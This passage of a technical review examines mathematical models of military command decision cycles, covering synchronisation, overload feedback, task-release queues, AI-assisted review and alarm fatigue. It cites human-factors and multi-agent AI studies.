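Ahern and colleagues then let losses affect command. In one version, losses weakened a side's ability to track its opponent. Blue again aimed 45 degrees ahead and Red 30. Blue led for most of the battle but was overtaken and destroyed. In the other version, a side that took losses tried harder to stay ahead. When both sides aimed 90 degrees ahead, Red fixed on Blue so tightly that its own coherence collapsed and it lost most of its effectiveness. This feedback is self-reinforcing because lower effectiveness brings further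 losses.

These models complicate the lesson usually drawn from Boyd, that cycling faster than an opponent gives an advantage. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) repeats that lesson. The table applies Ahern and colleagues' effectiveness factor to the two-party equation, assuming that both sides stay coherent and neither aims ahead.

| Speed advantage as a multiple of the coupling ($D/K$) | Faster side's average effectiveness |
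|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 82% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 10 | 53% |

Extra speed helps until the human and machine decision cycles are about to fall out of step, and then most of the benefit disappears. The best operating point is therefore very close to the point of failure, where a small increase in speed or a small loss of contact would remove most of the benefit.

But this result is partly assumed. Kalloniatis and Zuparic chose a sine function because they saw no advantage in repeatedly lapping an opponent, and the effectiveness factor has the same form. A battery that completes ten engagements while the attacker completes one clearly has an advantage, but the model does not count that advantage. The conclusion is therefore better suited to a contest in which each side must respond to the other's moves than to a race to shoot first.

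A slower side can also win. *Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties* (McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues, 2022) combines the same decision cycles with a model of two populations competing for resources. Blue could survive while deciding more slowly than Red if it aimed to be ahead of Red in the decision cycle and the speed difference stayed within the limit set by the coupling between them. Blue also replaced its losses slightly faster in this example, so its decisions were not the only reason it survived.

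### Measuring the coupling in people

The lock condition is proved for the equation, but applying it to a real command requires a value for $K$, which is much harder to measure than a cycle time. *Modelling distributed decision-making in Command and Control using stochastic network synchronisation* (Kalloniatis, McLennan-Smith and Roberts, 2020) represents a headquarters as a network of people and information systems with random disturbances. McLennan-Smith's thesis, *On the Simulation of Stochastic Processes and Noise Driven Synchronisation Models* (2019), applies such a model to data from a study of military headquarters staff in a routine scenario and a crisis.

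That work divided each person's coupling by the number of people they dealt with. Kalloniatis and McLennan-Smith (2023), in *Calibrating Coupling for Collaboration with Kuramoto*, later rejected this rule for human teams, because it implies that a team of any size can stay in step. They argued that both the sender and the receiver of information spread their attention across their contacts. In a team of $N$ people who all work with one another, each link then has strength $\sigma/(N-1)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the coupling before anyone divides their attention. The fastest or slowest member has $N-1$ links, so the total pull on that person is $\sigma/(N-1)$. If that person's speed differs from the group's by $\omega_{\max}$, the team holds together only while

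$$N \le 1 + \frac{\sigma}{\omega_{\max}}$$

Management research puts the largest workable team at between five and eight people. From this, Kalloniatis and McLennan-Smith estimated that $\sigma$ is roughly 5 to 10 times $\omega_{\max}$, depending on how the members' speeds are distributed. They tested the estimate on a different structure, a leader whose subordinates do not work with one another. If eight is the limit for a team, the model gives a limit of 9 to 14 people for this structure. Published figures for how many subordinates one person can manage run from five or six in early work to a maximum of 14 in later studies. The prediction falls within that range, but this is a weak test because the range is so wide.

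The calibration also gives only a ratio, not a time scale, and it covers teams without technological support. It therefore cannot show whether a staff with a ten-minute decision cycle could follow a machine with a one-minute cycle. In their 2026 model of social groups of several hundred people, Gallant and colleagues went back to dividing the coupling by the number of contacts, so it is still unsettled how coupling weakens as a group grows.

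In *C2 and the Kuramoto Model*, Dekker (2017) compared the Kuramoto model with a separate combat simulation in which eight infantry vehicles and eight artillery units had to agree on a leader. Of the six communication networks tested, those that synchronised well in the Kuramoto model also produced more agreement in the simulation. Both are computer models, and Dekker's angles stand for disagreement between plans. Dekker says the evidence does not cover the version in which angles are positions in a decision cycle. Dekker also found that the Kuramoto model can give a false alarm, because large rings of units can get stuck out of step for a mathematical reason with no military counterpart.

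The Blue and Red results have even less support. Kalloniatis and Zuparic, Zuparic and colleagues, and Ahern and colleagues in their first example all used the same network sizes and types for the two sides, and the same average speeds. McLennan-Smith and colleagues say that validating all such models is a challenge. The thresholds are mathematically reliable, but no one has shown that a real headquarters falls out of step at the predicted point.

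### AI agents as oscillators

*Synchronization Dynamics of Heterogeneous, Collaborative Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Mitra, 2025) applies the Kuramoto model to teams of AI agents. Each agent's phase represents its progress through a task, and a second variable represents its influence on the others. In simulations, stronger coupling synchronised the agents even when their speeds differed. Because the simulated agents were equations, the results could not show whether language models influence one another in proportion to the sine of their phase difference, as the Kuramoto model assumes.

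In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle, all running on the same language model. At every step an agent read a description of where the others were and chose to advance, stay or move back. No one told the agents to synchronise. With a GPT model, the agents aligned in all 12 runs when the description was a short numerical summary, and in none when it was a histogram (a count of the agents in each part of the circle). With a Claude model at the stronger of two couplings, they aligned in every run with the histogram and in none with the summary.

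The starting positions and the rules of movement were the same throughout. The summary leaves out some detail that the histogram keeps, which might explain part of the difference. But when Ezaki and colleagues gave the GPT model identical numbers in a different layout, its choices still changed. They did not test whether layout alone could produce or disrupt synchronisation in a group.

The Claude agents reading the summary also tended to move towards a cluster of others, as the sine rule requires, but they still failed to align. A group may therefore fail to lock even when each agent corrects in roughly the right direction. In a command that uses such agents, $K$ would depend on the model and on the wording of its status reports, and a software update could change either without changing the cycle time.

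## Overload: when wrong orders create more decisions

A staff that has to keep pace with a fast machine has less time for each decision, so it makes more mistakes, and some of those mistakes create more work. Suppose a headquarters orders a company to cross a bridge that no longer exists. The company asks where else to cross, the neighbouring unit asks who will cover its flank, and the supply convoy needs a new route. The staff must now make three more decisions because of one wrong order, while more orders arrive from higher command.

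Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016), in *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, describe this feedback with a pair of equations that they first presented in 2001.

### The model

In each time step, a headquarters receives $u$ new orders from higher command and $x_2$ requests for decisions from the field. Its total load is $x_1$. A share $f(x_1)$ of the commands it sends out is wrong, and each wrong command creates $K$ new requests:

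$$x_1(k+1) = u + x_2(k)$$

$$x_2(k+1) = K\,x_1(k)\,f(x_1(k))$$

Here $k$ counts the time steps. $K$ is large when a wrong command badly confuses forces in the field, or when the opponent is good at exploiting that confusion. This $K$ is unrelated to the coupling in the Kuramoto model.

The error share $f$ rises with load along an S-shaped curve:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-a)/b}}$$

At a load of $a$, half the commands are wrong. The smaller $b$ is, the more abruptly errors rise around that point.

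If the error share $f$ stayed constant, the feedback would be mild. Each command would create an average of $Kf$ further decisions, each of those would create $Kf$ more, and the total load would be $u/(1-Kf)$. With $K = 2$ and 5 per cent of commands wrong, the load would be only 11 per cent larger than the flow of new orders, $u$. The feedback becomes dangerous because $f$ rises as the load grows.

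At an equilibrium, the load stays the same from step to step. Setting $x_1 = u + Kx_1f(x_1)$ and rearranging gives

$$u = x_1\bigl(1-Kf(x_1)\bigr)$$

To test whether the equilibrium is stable, add a small extra load. Two steps later, once the resulting mistakes have come back from the field, the extra load has changed by a factor of $K$ times the slope of $x f(x)$. It dies out only if

$$K\bigl[f(x_1) + x_1 f'(x_1)\bigr] < 1$$

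The first term in the bracket is the chance that an extra command is wrong. The second is the damage it does to all the other commands by leaving less time for them. Near a collapse, the second term is usually much larger. The left-hand side reaches 1 exactly where $u$ stops rising with $x_1$, so the staff becomes unstable at the largest flow of new orders it can sustain.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented and do not come from Hubbard and colleagues. Let $a = 10$ and $b = 1$, so that half the commands are wrong at a load of 10, and let $K = 2$. When 6.3 new orders arrive per step, the load settles at 6.9 and about 4 per cent of commands are wrong. When about 6.38 arrive per step, about 6 per cent are wrong. Above that rate there is no equilibrium.

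Suppose the staff starts with no problems outstanding and higher command sends 6.5 orders per step, which is 2 per cent too many. Over the next eight rounds (a round is two steps, one for the commands to go out and one for the problems to return), the load rises from 6.5 to 8.0 and the error share from 3 to 12 per cent. Over the following four rounds, the load goes to 8.4, 9.4, 13 and 31, and by then nearly every command is wrong. Once the load passes 10, more than half the commands are wrong and each of those creates two more decisions, so the result is a runaway in which the load grows even if higher command sends no new orders ($u = 0$).

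A brief surge can also overload a staff at a flow of orders it could normally sustain. At 6.3 orders per step, a surge that raises the load from 6.9 to above 7.7 starts the same runaway growth, which continues after the surge ends.

| New decisions per wrong command ($K$) | Largest flow of new orders before collapse | Commands wrong at that flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.79 | 26% |
| 1 | 7.05 | 12% |
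| 2 | 6.38 | 6% |
| 4 | 5.75 | 3% |

Each doubling of $K$ lowers the sustainable flow by only about a tenth but roughly halves the share of wrong commands at which the collapse begins. At $K = 4$, the collapse begins when 97 per cent of the staff's commands are still right.

When $K$ is 0.5, the collapse is limited, because each wrong command creates less than one new decision on average and the load cannot stay above twice the flow of new orders for long. Hubbard and colleagues call the system theoretically stable whenever $K$ is below 1, but warn that errors can still rise rapidly. In the example, the error share jumps from 26 per cent to more than 99 as the flow passes 7.79. Reducing the flow to 7.7 does not reverse the jump. The staff recovers only when the flow falls below about 6.71, and the error share then drops to 4 per cent. At a flow of 7, the same staff could be getting 6 per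 cent of its commands wrong or 97 per cent, depending on whether it has already collapsed. Because of this hysteresis, a commander who waits for the collapse before cutting the workload must cut it much further than would have been needed to prevent the collapse. With $K$ below about 0.32, errors still rise steeply with the flow, but there is no jump.

In their simulations, Hubbard and colleagues saw consistent symptoms well before the collapse. The equations suggest that slow recovery from small disturbances is one symptom a real staff could look for. In the example with $K = 2$, a staff receiving 5 orders per step has only 9 per cent of a small extra load left after one round, but at 6.3 orders per step, about two-thirds is left.

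### How load affects accuracy

The hysteresis depends on the shape of the error curve. Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people make more mistakes when they must decide faster, and that the relation is S-shaped, but mostly in simple laboratory tasks. Hubbard and colleagues concede that there is little conclusive evidence for complex tasks such as team decisions.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) used a more military task. Participants watched a simulated radar screen, clicked on moving objects to read details such as speed, altitude and origin, and followed a decision tree to label each one hostile or non-hostile. Following the tree perfectly would catch 87 per cent of the hostile objects and mislabel 4.6 per cent of the non-hostile ones. Each classification took 9 to 15 seconds, and participants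 received 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in each two-minute round.

A simple rule, in which people classify ten objects properly and label any others at random, matched the measured rates to within 10 percentage points. Under this rule, at 15 objects the share of hostile objects caught falls to about 75 per cent, and the share of harmless objects labelled hostile rises from about 5 per cent to about 20 per cent.

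The software assigned these random labels to whatever a participant had left unfinished. The experiment therefore mainly measured how many objects people could get through, and to a lesser extent how well they judged the ones they reached. Kaza and colleagues also discarded the data of the 10 participants, out of 28, who had completed less than 55 per cent of their tasks, so the results leave out the people who struggled most.

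The distinction matters for the overload model because, on the S-curve, one more task makes all the other decisions worse. Under the ten-then-random rule, a task beyond the tenth has an even chance of being wrong but doesn't affect the first ten. The slope of $x f(x)$ is then only about one half, and the staff collapses only if $K$ is above 2. A staff with $K = 0.5$ would get gradually worse or better as its workload rose or fell, with no hysteresis.

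Some evidence suggests that high workload worsens the decisions people complete. In *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2023), people searched for mines in simulated underwater video. At the faster of two video speeds, people whom a statistical model placed in a high-workload state found a clearly smaller share of the mines. At the slower speed there was little difference. But the model estimated workload partly from how many mines people found, so the comparison is somewhat circular.

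### Collapse in a network of headquarters

Hubbard and colleagues then simulated a hierarchy. Each unit received messages from its superior, added its own errors depending on its load, passed the messages down, and sent requests for clarification back up. The simulation capped the number of messages, so a collapse appeared as wrong commands rather than an endless queue.

As more commands flowed from the top, the share of wrong commands reaching the field stayed almost constant at first, then rose sharply. A struggling unit sent more requests to its superior, who then made more mistakes and passed them on to all subordinates, including those that had been coping. Overload could therefore spread from a weak battalion to a strong one even if the two never communicated.

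In a second network, a central component counted the requests coming back from each subordinate and sent fewer messages to those that returned the most. This component also made errors under load. The network withstood a higher flow from above than the first, and it tolerated a more uneven spread of demands from the field across units, but it failed just as suddenly. Redistribution uses the slack in one unit to relieve another, so it gives no protection once every unit is busy.

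### The case for command by negation

An overloaded headquarters has to ignore some of its messages. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that each ignored message holds up an action under command by permission, but not under command by negation, where subordinates act unless told not to. Subordinates who solve their own problems also send fewer requests, which lowers $K$.

They offer command by negation as a suggestion to test, because their model is too abstract to support firm recommendations. A strong objection is that command by negation reduces work by giving up some checks on targets. The model treats a request from the field only as a burden, but in a real command it is also a chance to notice that the target is friendly.

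Suppose a group of batteries reports 60 planned engagements an hour and the commander can examine 20. If each engagement needs the commander's permission, the other 40 do not happen, and some of the incoming missiles get through. If engagements go ahead unless the commander vetoes them, all 40 proceed unexamined. If 2 per cent of those 40 are against friendly aircraft, the batteries shoot at a friendly aircraft about once every 75 minutes. Even when the commander does examine an engagement, a veto helps only if there is still time to stop the shot.

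Shooting down a friendly aircraft also creates far more work than misdirecting a convoy. Allies demand explanations, investigators want records, and every battery asks whether its orders have changed. Command by negation may therefore reduce routine requests while letting through the few errors that create the most new decisions. It could raise or lower $K$, and the model does not show which because it treats all wrong commands as equal.

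### Releasing tasks at the right moment

In the overload model, errors depend on the load at that moment. People also tire, and they can be slow when they have had nothing to do. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, studied a queue in which the time an operator takes over a task depends on how busy the operator has recently been. Let $z$ be a running measure of recent work, between 0 and 1. It follows

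$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{w-z}{\tau}$$

where $w$ is 1 while the operator works and 0 during rest, and $\tau$ sets how long past work keeps its effect. A task begun in state $z$ takes a time $S(z)$. The proof allows any smooth bowl-shaped curve for $S$ that rises steeply enough at high workloads. In an earlier experiment with human operators, Savla, Frazzoli and others had found such a U-shape, with people slowest when they were either very idle or very busy.

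Consider one task followed by just enough rest to bring the operator back to the starting state. The whole cycle takes

$$T(z) = \tau \ln\left(1 + \frac{e^{S(z)/\tau}-1}{z}\right)$$

Some starting state makes this cycle as short as possible. Savla and Frazzoli prove that no schedule can sustain more than one task per shortest cycle. They show that any long run of tasks that ends in the state where it began can be cut up and rearranged into single-task cycles, so it takes at least as long as the same number of shortest cycles.

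They then prove that a simple rule achieves this rate. The rule gives the operator the next task only when $z$ is at or below the best starting state, and otherwise lets the operator rest, even if tasks are waiting.

In an invented example, let $S(z) = 2 + 12(z-0.5)^2$ minutes and $\tau = 20$ minutes. An operator who works without a break drifts towards $z = 1$, where each task takes 5 minutes and the operator completes 12 an hour. The best threshold is about 0.64. An operator held to it spends 2.2 minutes on each task, rests for 1.2 minutes after it, and completes nearly 18 tasks an hour.

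Suppose 15 tasks arrive each hour. An operator who starts each task on arrival can keep up indefinitely. But if ten extra tasks arrive at once, the operator has to work without a pause, slows down, and eventually takes 5 minutes per task while a new one arrives every 4. The queue then grows without limit, even though the arrival rate has returned to normal. With the threshold, the operator clears the backlog within about four hours. Like the headquarters with $K = 0.5$, an operator without the threshold can be in two very different conditions at the same workload.

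The proof assumes that identical tasks arrive at regular intervals. Lin, La and Martins (2019), in *Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Activity-Dependent Server Performance*, showed that a threshold is still enough when tasks arrive at random, and when performance rises and falls irregularly with workload.

Recent proposals for supervising AI agents contain similar rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each human reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that a cap on review time keeps each reviewer's load bounded however much work arrives. It argues that the cap replaces a hidden decline in review quality with an open choice about what to leave waiting.

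All these rules make tasks wait, which is a weakness in combat. In Savla and Frazzoli's theorem, "stable" means only that the queue stays finite, so waits can still be long. A four-hour wait may be acceptable for analysts sorting last week's imagery, but an operator cannot rest before responding to an incoming missile.

### Choosing which decisions to drop

When decisions cannot wait, an overloaded operator must hurry all of them or abandon some. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010) gives the best policy for an operator whose chance of being right rises in an S-curve with the time spent on a task. In the paper's example, ten tasks must share 30 seconds, and the chance of a correct answer after $t$ seconds is $1/(1+e^{5-t})$. Giving each task 3 seconds yields 1.2 correct answers on average. The best policy drops six tasks and gives the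 other four 7.5 seconds each, which yields 3.7.

The result follows from the S-curve, on which the first few seconds of thought barely improve accuracy. If accuracy rose fastest at the start, dividing the time equally would be best. The calculation also assigns zero value to both dropped tasks and wrong answers. For a battery, dropping a track means letting it through or leaving it to the computer, and either can be worse than guessing.

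Kaza and colleagues tested a way to choose which tasks a person should see. Software sorted batches of 30 radar objects using a cruder decision tree than the one the person used. In half the rounds, it sent the person seven objects without regard to what it had observed about them. In the other half, it sent the objects for which a human decision would most reduce the expected cost, given the person's accuracy at that workload. The 14 participants whose data counted received roughly similar numbers of objects either way, but the cost of errors was significantly lower under the selective policy. Software can therefore help an overloaded person by choosing their tasks better, without reducing the number of tasks.

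People do not seem to manage this trade-off well on their own. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) gives conditions under which an operator should switch between careful and quick work at certain queue lengths, which depend on the operator's mental state. In Gupta and Srivastava's mine search, which involved 100 people in five groups, participants could see how many videos were waiting, but queue length barely affected the speed they chose. When software chose the speed based on the queue and estimated workload, average scores rose by 26.5 per cent.

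Two more groups could also hand videos over to an automated searcher. The software's choices beat people's own by 50.3 per cent in these groups, a larger gain than without the option, but both groups scored lower than their counterparts without it: an average of 911 against 1,317 when people chose for themselves, and 1,370 against 1,666 when software chose. The experiment set the automated searcher's accuracy at only 30 per cent, so a better machine might have reversed this result. The scoring also penalised long queues by a fixed amount, so the scores depend on the balance the experimenters chose between speed and accuracy.

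### What AI changes in the model

AI can change every quantity in the overload model. Its most obvious benefit is lowering the share of wrong commands. Since $K$ and $f$ appear in the equilibrium only as a product, software that halves the error share at every load has the same effect as halving $K$. In the worked example with $K = 2$, this raises the largest sustainable flow from 6.38 to 7.05, or by about 10 per cent. The staff could still collapse if the same software also raised the flow of orders by 20 per cent, from 6 to 7.2 per step. If, instead of halving errors, the software helped the staff absorb a fifth more work, moving $a$ from 10 to 12, the limit would rise further, to about 8.15.

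Whether AI adds capacity depends on the work it leaves for people. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that can do each task by hand or review an AI draft, with undetected errors coming back later as rework. AI relieves an overloaded team only if

$$r + p\,\mu < h$$

where $r$ is the review time, $p$ the chance that an error escapes, $\mu$ the average time needed to repair it, and $h$ the time to do the task by hand. How fast the AI produces its draft does not matter. In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour to review, and 15 per cent of drafts come back for repairs that average about 2 hours 20 minutes, which makes 51 minutes in all. A team that can supply one hour of attention per hour and receives 1.1 tasks per hour must send at least 61 per cent of them through the AI to keep its queue finite. Above about 1.18 tasks per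 hour, even sending all of them is not enough.

An occasional long repair also delays every task queued behind it, which the average does not show. With the same figures and 0.6 tasks arriving per hour, the average wait before work starts on a task is about 50 minutes by hand and 60 with AI, even though the AI route takes less of the team's time. The AI route gives shorter waits only above about 0.76 tasks per hour, when the manual team is close to its limit. In a headquarters that is quiet most of the time, AI could therefore lengthen waits on ordinary days but still keep the team from being overwhelmed on the busiest ones.

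A busy reviewer also has a reason to check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one draft delays all the others, so the best policy is to check only drafts whose apparent risk of error is above a threshold that rises with congestion. In one calculation, the threshold rose from 11 to 33 per cent as risky drafts became more common, so the reviewer passed drafts unread if they seemed to have less than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Errors can therefore rise with load even when the reviewer is neither tired nor careless. The threshold is lower when escaped errors are more harmful, so a reviewer of air strikes should check far more than a reviewer of invoices under the same pressure. The model is purely theoretical, and its assumption that reviewers correctly balance delay against errors is hard to reconcile with Gupta and Srivastava's experiment, in which people ignored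 the queue.

The flow of decisions, $u$, may rise because AI finds more to decide about. A sensor network that picks out 200 possible targets a day where analysts used to find 20 gives the staff ten times as many approvals, and false alarms add to the count. A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76 per cent, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent, so a command that chose the first would have about a third more reviewing to do.

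The effect on $K$ is the hardest to predict and may be the most dangerous. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists cascades, in which one error influences several later events, among the ways AI agents fail. If planning software copies a wrong grid reference into the orders of ten units, each unit may need a new decision before anyone finds the original mistake. AI agents in the field could also lower $K$, for instance by finding the stranded company another bridge without asking headquarters. Headquarters would then have one fewer problem, but unless the agents reported the change, it would keep sending convoys to the bridge that no longer exists.

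## Alert fatigue: how false alarms change the response to true ones

False alarms take up a staff's time and can change how people respond to real ones. *Alert fatigue* means responding to alarms more slowly or less often after many false or unimportant ones. It threatens stability when a command reacts to a missed threat by making its alarms more sensitive, because the extra false alarms may cause the staff to miss the next one.

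### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

Let $p$ be the share of tracks that are real threats, $H$ the share of those threats that the machine flags, and $F$ the share of harmless tracks that it also flags. The share of alarms that are real is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{pH}{pH+(1-p)F}$$

Suppose one track in 1,000 is a threat, and the machine flags 99 per cent of threats and 1 per cent of harmless tracks. Out of 100,000 tracks, it flags 99 of the 100 threats and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 9 per cent of its 1,098 alarms are real.

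Better detection hardly helps, since a detection rate of 100 per cent would add only one real alarm to the 1,098. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent without lowering the detection rate would make half the alarms real. Getty, Swets and colleagues point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value (PPV).

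The PPV also changes with the situation. In a raid where one track in ten is hostile, 92 per cent of the same machine's alarms are real. A crew that has spent months learning to expect only 9 per cent of alarms to be real could still expect that during the raid. The problem is worst for the rarest attacks, such as nuclear ones.

### Where to set the threshold

*Signal detection theory* separates how well a detector can tell two things apart from how readily it sounds the alarm. Suppose the machine gives every track a score, and the scores of harmless and hostile tracks form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres is the detector's sensitivity. For the machine above, it is 4.65 standard deviations, with the alarm threshold halfway between. Moving the threshold leaves the sensitivity unchanged and trades misses against false alarms:

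| Harmless tracks flagged | Threats flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 2% |
| 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 82% | 89% |

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. If a miss costs $C_M$ and a false alarm costs $C_F$, the machine should sound the alarm when a track's score is at least

$$\frac{(1-p)\,C_F}{p\,C_M}$$

times as likely to come from a hostile track as from a harmless one. At the halfway threshold the two are equally likely, so this threshold is best when a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm. A designer who puts the costs that far apart is right to build an alarm that is wrong ten times out of eleven.

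But in the formula, the harm from a false alarm is fixed. If each false alarm also makes the crew less likely to respond to the next real one, the actual harm is greater and the best threshold is stricter.

### Compliance and reliance

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. *Compliance* is acting when it sounds, and *reliance* is relaxing and turning to other work when it is silent. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, because they make the alarm weaker evidence of danger. Misses give people a reason to rely less, because they make silence weaker evidence of safety. If people responded only to the evidence, false alarms would affect only compliance and misses would affect only reliance.

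Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students, who kept a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave false alarms on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

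When a true alarm sounded, students with the perfect alarm responded in 0.41 seconds and those with the miss-prone alarm in 0.37. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds for the group with no alarm. The students with the false-alarm-prone system still accepted 93 per cent of the true alarms, so the main effect was delay, probably because they checked the gauge before responding.

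As Meyer's distinction predicts, the misses reduced reliance but not compliance. The false alarms, however, reduced both. Students who had experienced many false alarms tracked the target worse even while the alarm was silent, although this alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms could damage trust in the whole system. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports consistent eye-tracking results from a drone simulator, where frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the raw data and away from their other tasks.

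Other evidence favours the more sensitive alarm. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots an air-traffic conflict alarm that was right 75 per cent of the time. The pilots did better on both the warnings and their other task when false alarms outnumbered misses four to one than when the two were equally common. Dixon and colleagues compared alarms that made only one kind of error, while this alarm made both. A moderate excess of false alarms may therefore do less harm than their result suggests.

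### The cry-wolf experiments

The name *cry-wolf effect* comes from the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes experiments in which people faced the threat of an electric shock. When a threatened shock did not come, they responded less strongly to the next threat. Breznitz studied fear and protective action separately, because a person can feel less afraid and still take cover. In one design, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began.

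Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* that about 90 per cent of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, while about 10 per cent responded to all of the alarms or to none. Matching can reduce accuracy. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, and ignoring a true alarm is as serious as responding to a false one, a person who responds to every alarm is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for a person who responds to a random 75 per cent of them.

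If a crew matched in this way with the machine in the table, it would respond to alarms for 2, 9, 46 and 74 per cent of all threats, from the top row to the bottom. The most sensitive setting would therefore be the worst for the crew and machine together. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per cent, the share would drop to 64 per cent because the machine would miss about a third of the threats. These figures assume that a habit seen in the laboratory would hold in conditions that Bliss and colleagues did not test, and a crew expecting missiles has more reason to respond than a student does.

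The best-known estimate of how reliable automation must be to help its users comes from a 2007 analysis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who combined 35 results from 20 studies. Automation that was right more than about 70 per cent of the time improved performance over working unaided, and less reliable automation made it worse. Reliability explained 41 per cent of the variation between results, so the 70 per cent figure is an average with a wide spread around it.

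The 70 per cent rule is also easy to misapply. Reliability usually means the share of all the machine's judgements that are correct, including its judgements that no alarm is needed. The machine that flags 1 per cent of harmless tracks is 99 per cent reliable by this measure, far above the break-even point, yet 91 per cent of its alarms are false when one track in a thousand is a threat. Half the trials in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues contained a failure, so a rule drawn from tasks like that cannot set a standard for air defence, where threats may be far rarer.

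### When people can check

Many of these experiments let people only respond to an alarm or ignore it, but a real crew can often check it first. If checking causes a loss $c$ and missing a threat causes a loss $C_M$, checking is better than ignoring whenever the PPV is above $c/C_M$. At a PPV of 9 per cent, ignoring an alarm is better only if the loss from checking is more than 9 per cent of the loss from a missed threat. For an incoming missile it seldom is, unless checking one track means leaving another unwatched.

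If 9 per cent of alarms are real, a crew makes about eleven checks for each real threat. If each check takes two minutes, 30 alarms an hour take up all of the crew's time, and it must ignore any further alarms, however seriously it takes them.

In four experiments with a simulated chemical plant, published in 2014, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues found that many people ignored alarms with a low positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are true) when they could not check them. When people could check, they left far fewer alarms unanswered, even if checking took more effort. They began to ignore alarms again when the experimenters made their other task heavier.

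Pooled data from two decades of alarm experiments, up to 2021, show that people gradually adjust their responses to how reliable the alarms are. For every 10-point rise in the positive predictive value (PPV), the percentage of alarms that are true, people followed about 7 per cent more of the alarms without checking, and they checked fewer. Checking became more common than blind acceptance when the PPV fell below about 70 per cent, although the figures on checking come from only three publications.

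### Nurses and doctors

Some of the best measurements of how people respond to alarms at work come from hospitals. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 13 per cent of alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care, and 1 per cent on a general ward, called for any action. When a patient's monitors had produced fewer than 30 unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours, nurses outside the room took an estimated 2.8 minutes to respond to a potentially critical alarm in intensive care and 7.7 minutes on the ward. When the monitors had produced at least 80, the estimates were 8.5 and 15.6 minutes.

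The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A larger study by the same group, described in Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), did adjust for such factors and found that the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Its recordings covered 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms, 50 of which required action. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes and those with more than two in 10.6, so workload may explain part of the earlier result.

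The average delay also hid nurses' considerable skill in judging which alarms were urgent. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 for other alarms. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that they reached patients who needed action in under a minute on average. A nurse who responds slowly to a harmless alarm may do so because they know the patient, not because they are fatigued. An air defence crew knows less about an unfamiliar track than a nurse knows about a patient.

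Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, separated two explanations for alert fatigue that people often merge. One is overload, in which too many alerts compete for attention at once, and the other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert as it is repeated over time. Their records covered 112 clinicians and more than 1.2 million on-screen reminders about patient care. Each extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30 per cent lower chance that a clinician would accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for every 5-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But they found no decline in acceptance of six newly introduced reminders over the following months.

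That null result is based on six reminders and 46 clinicians. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that doctors' acceptance of alerts asking them to recruit patients for a trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. If overload causes such a decline, a crew should recover soon after the number of alarms drops, but if people have learned to distrust the alarm, hysteresis may keep their response low for much longer.

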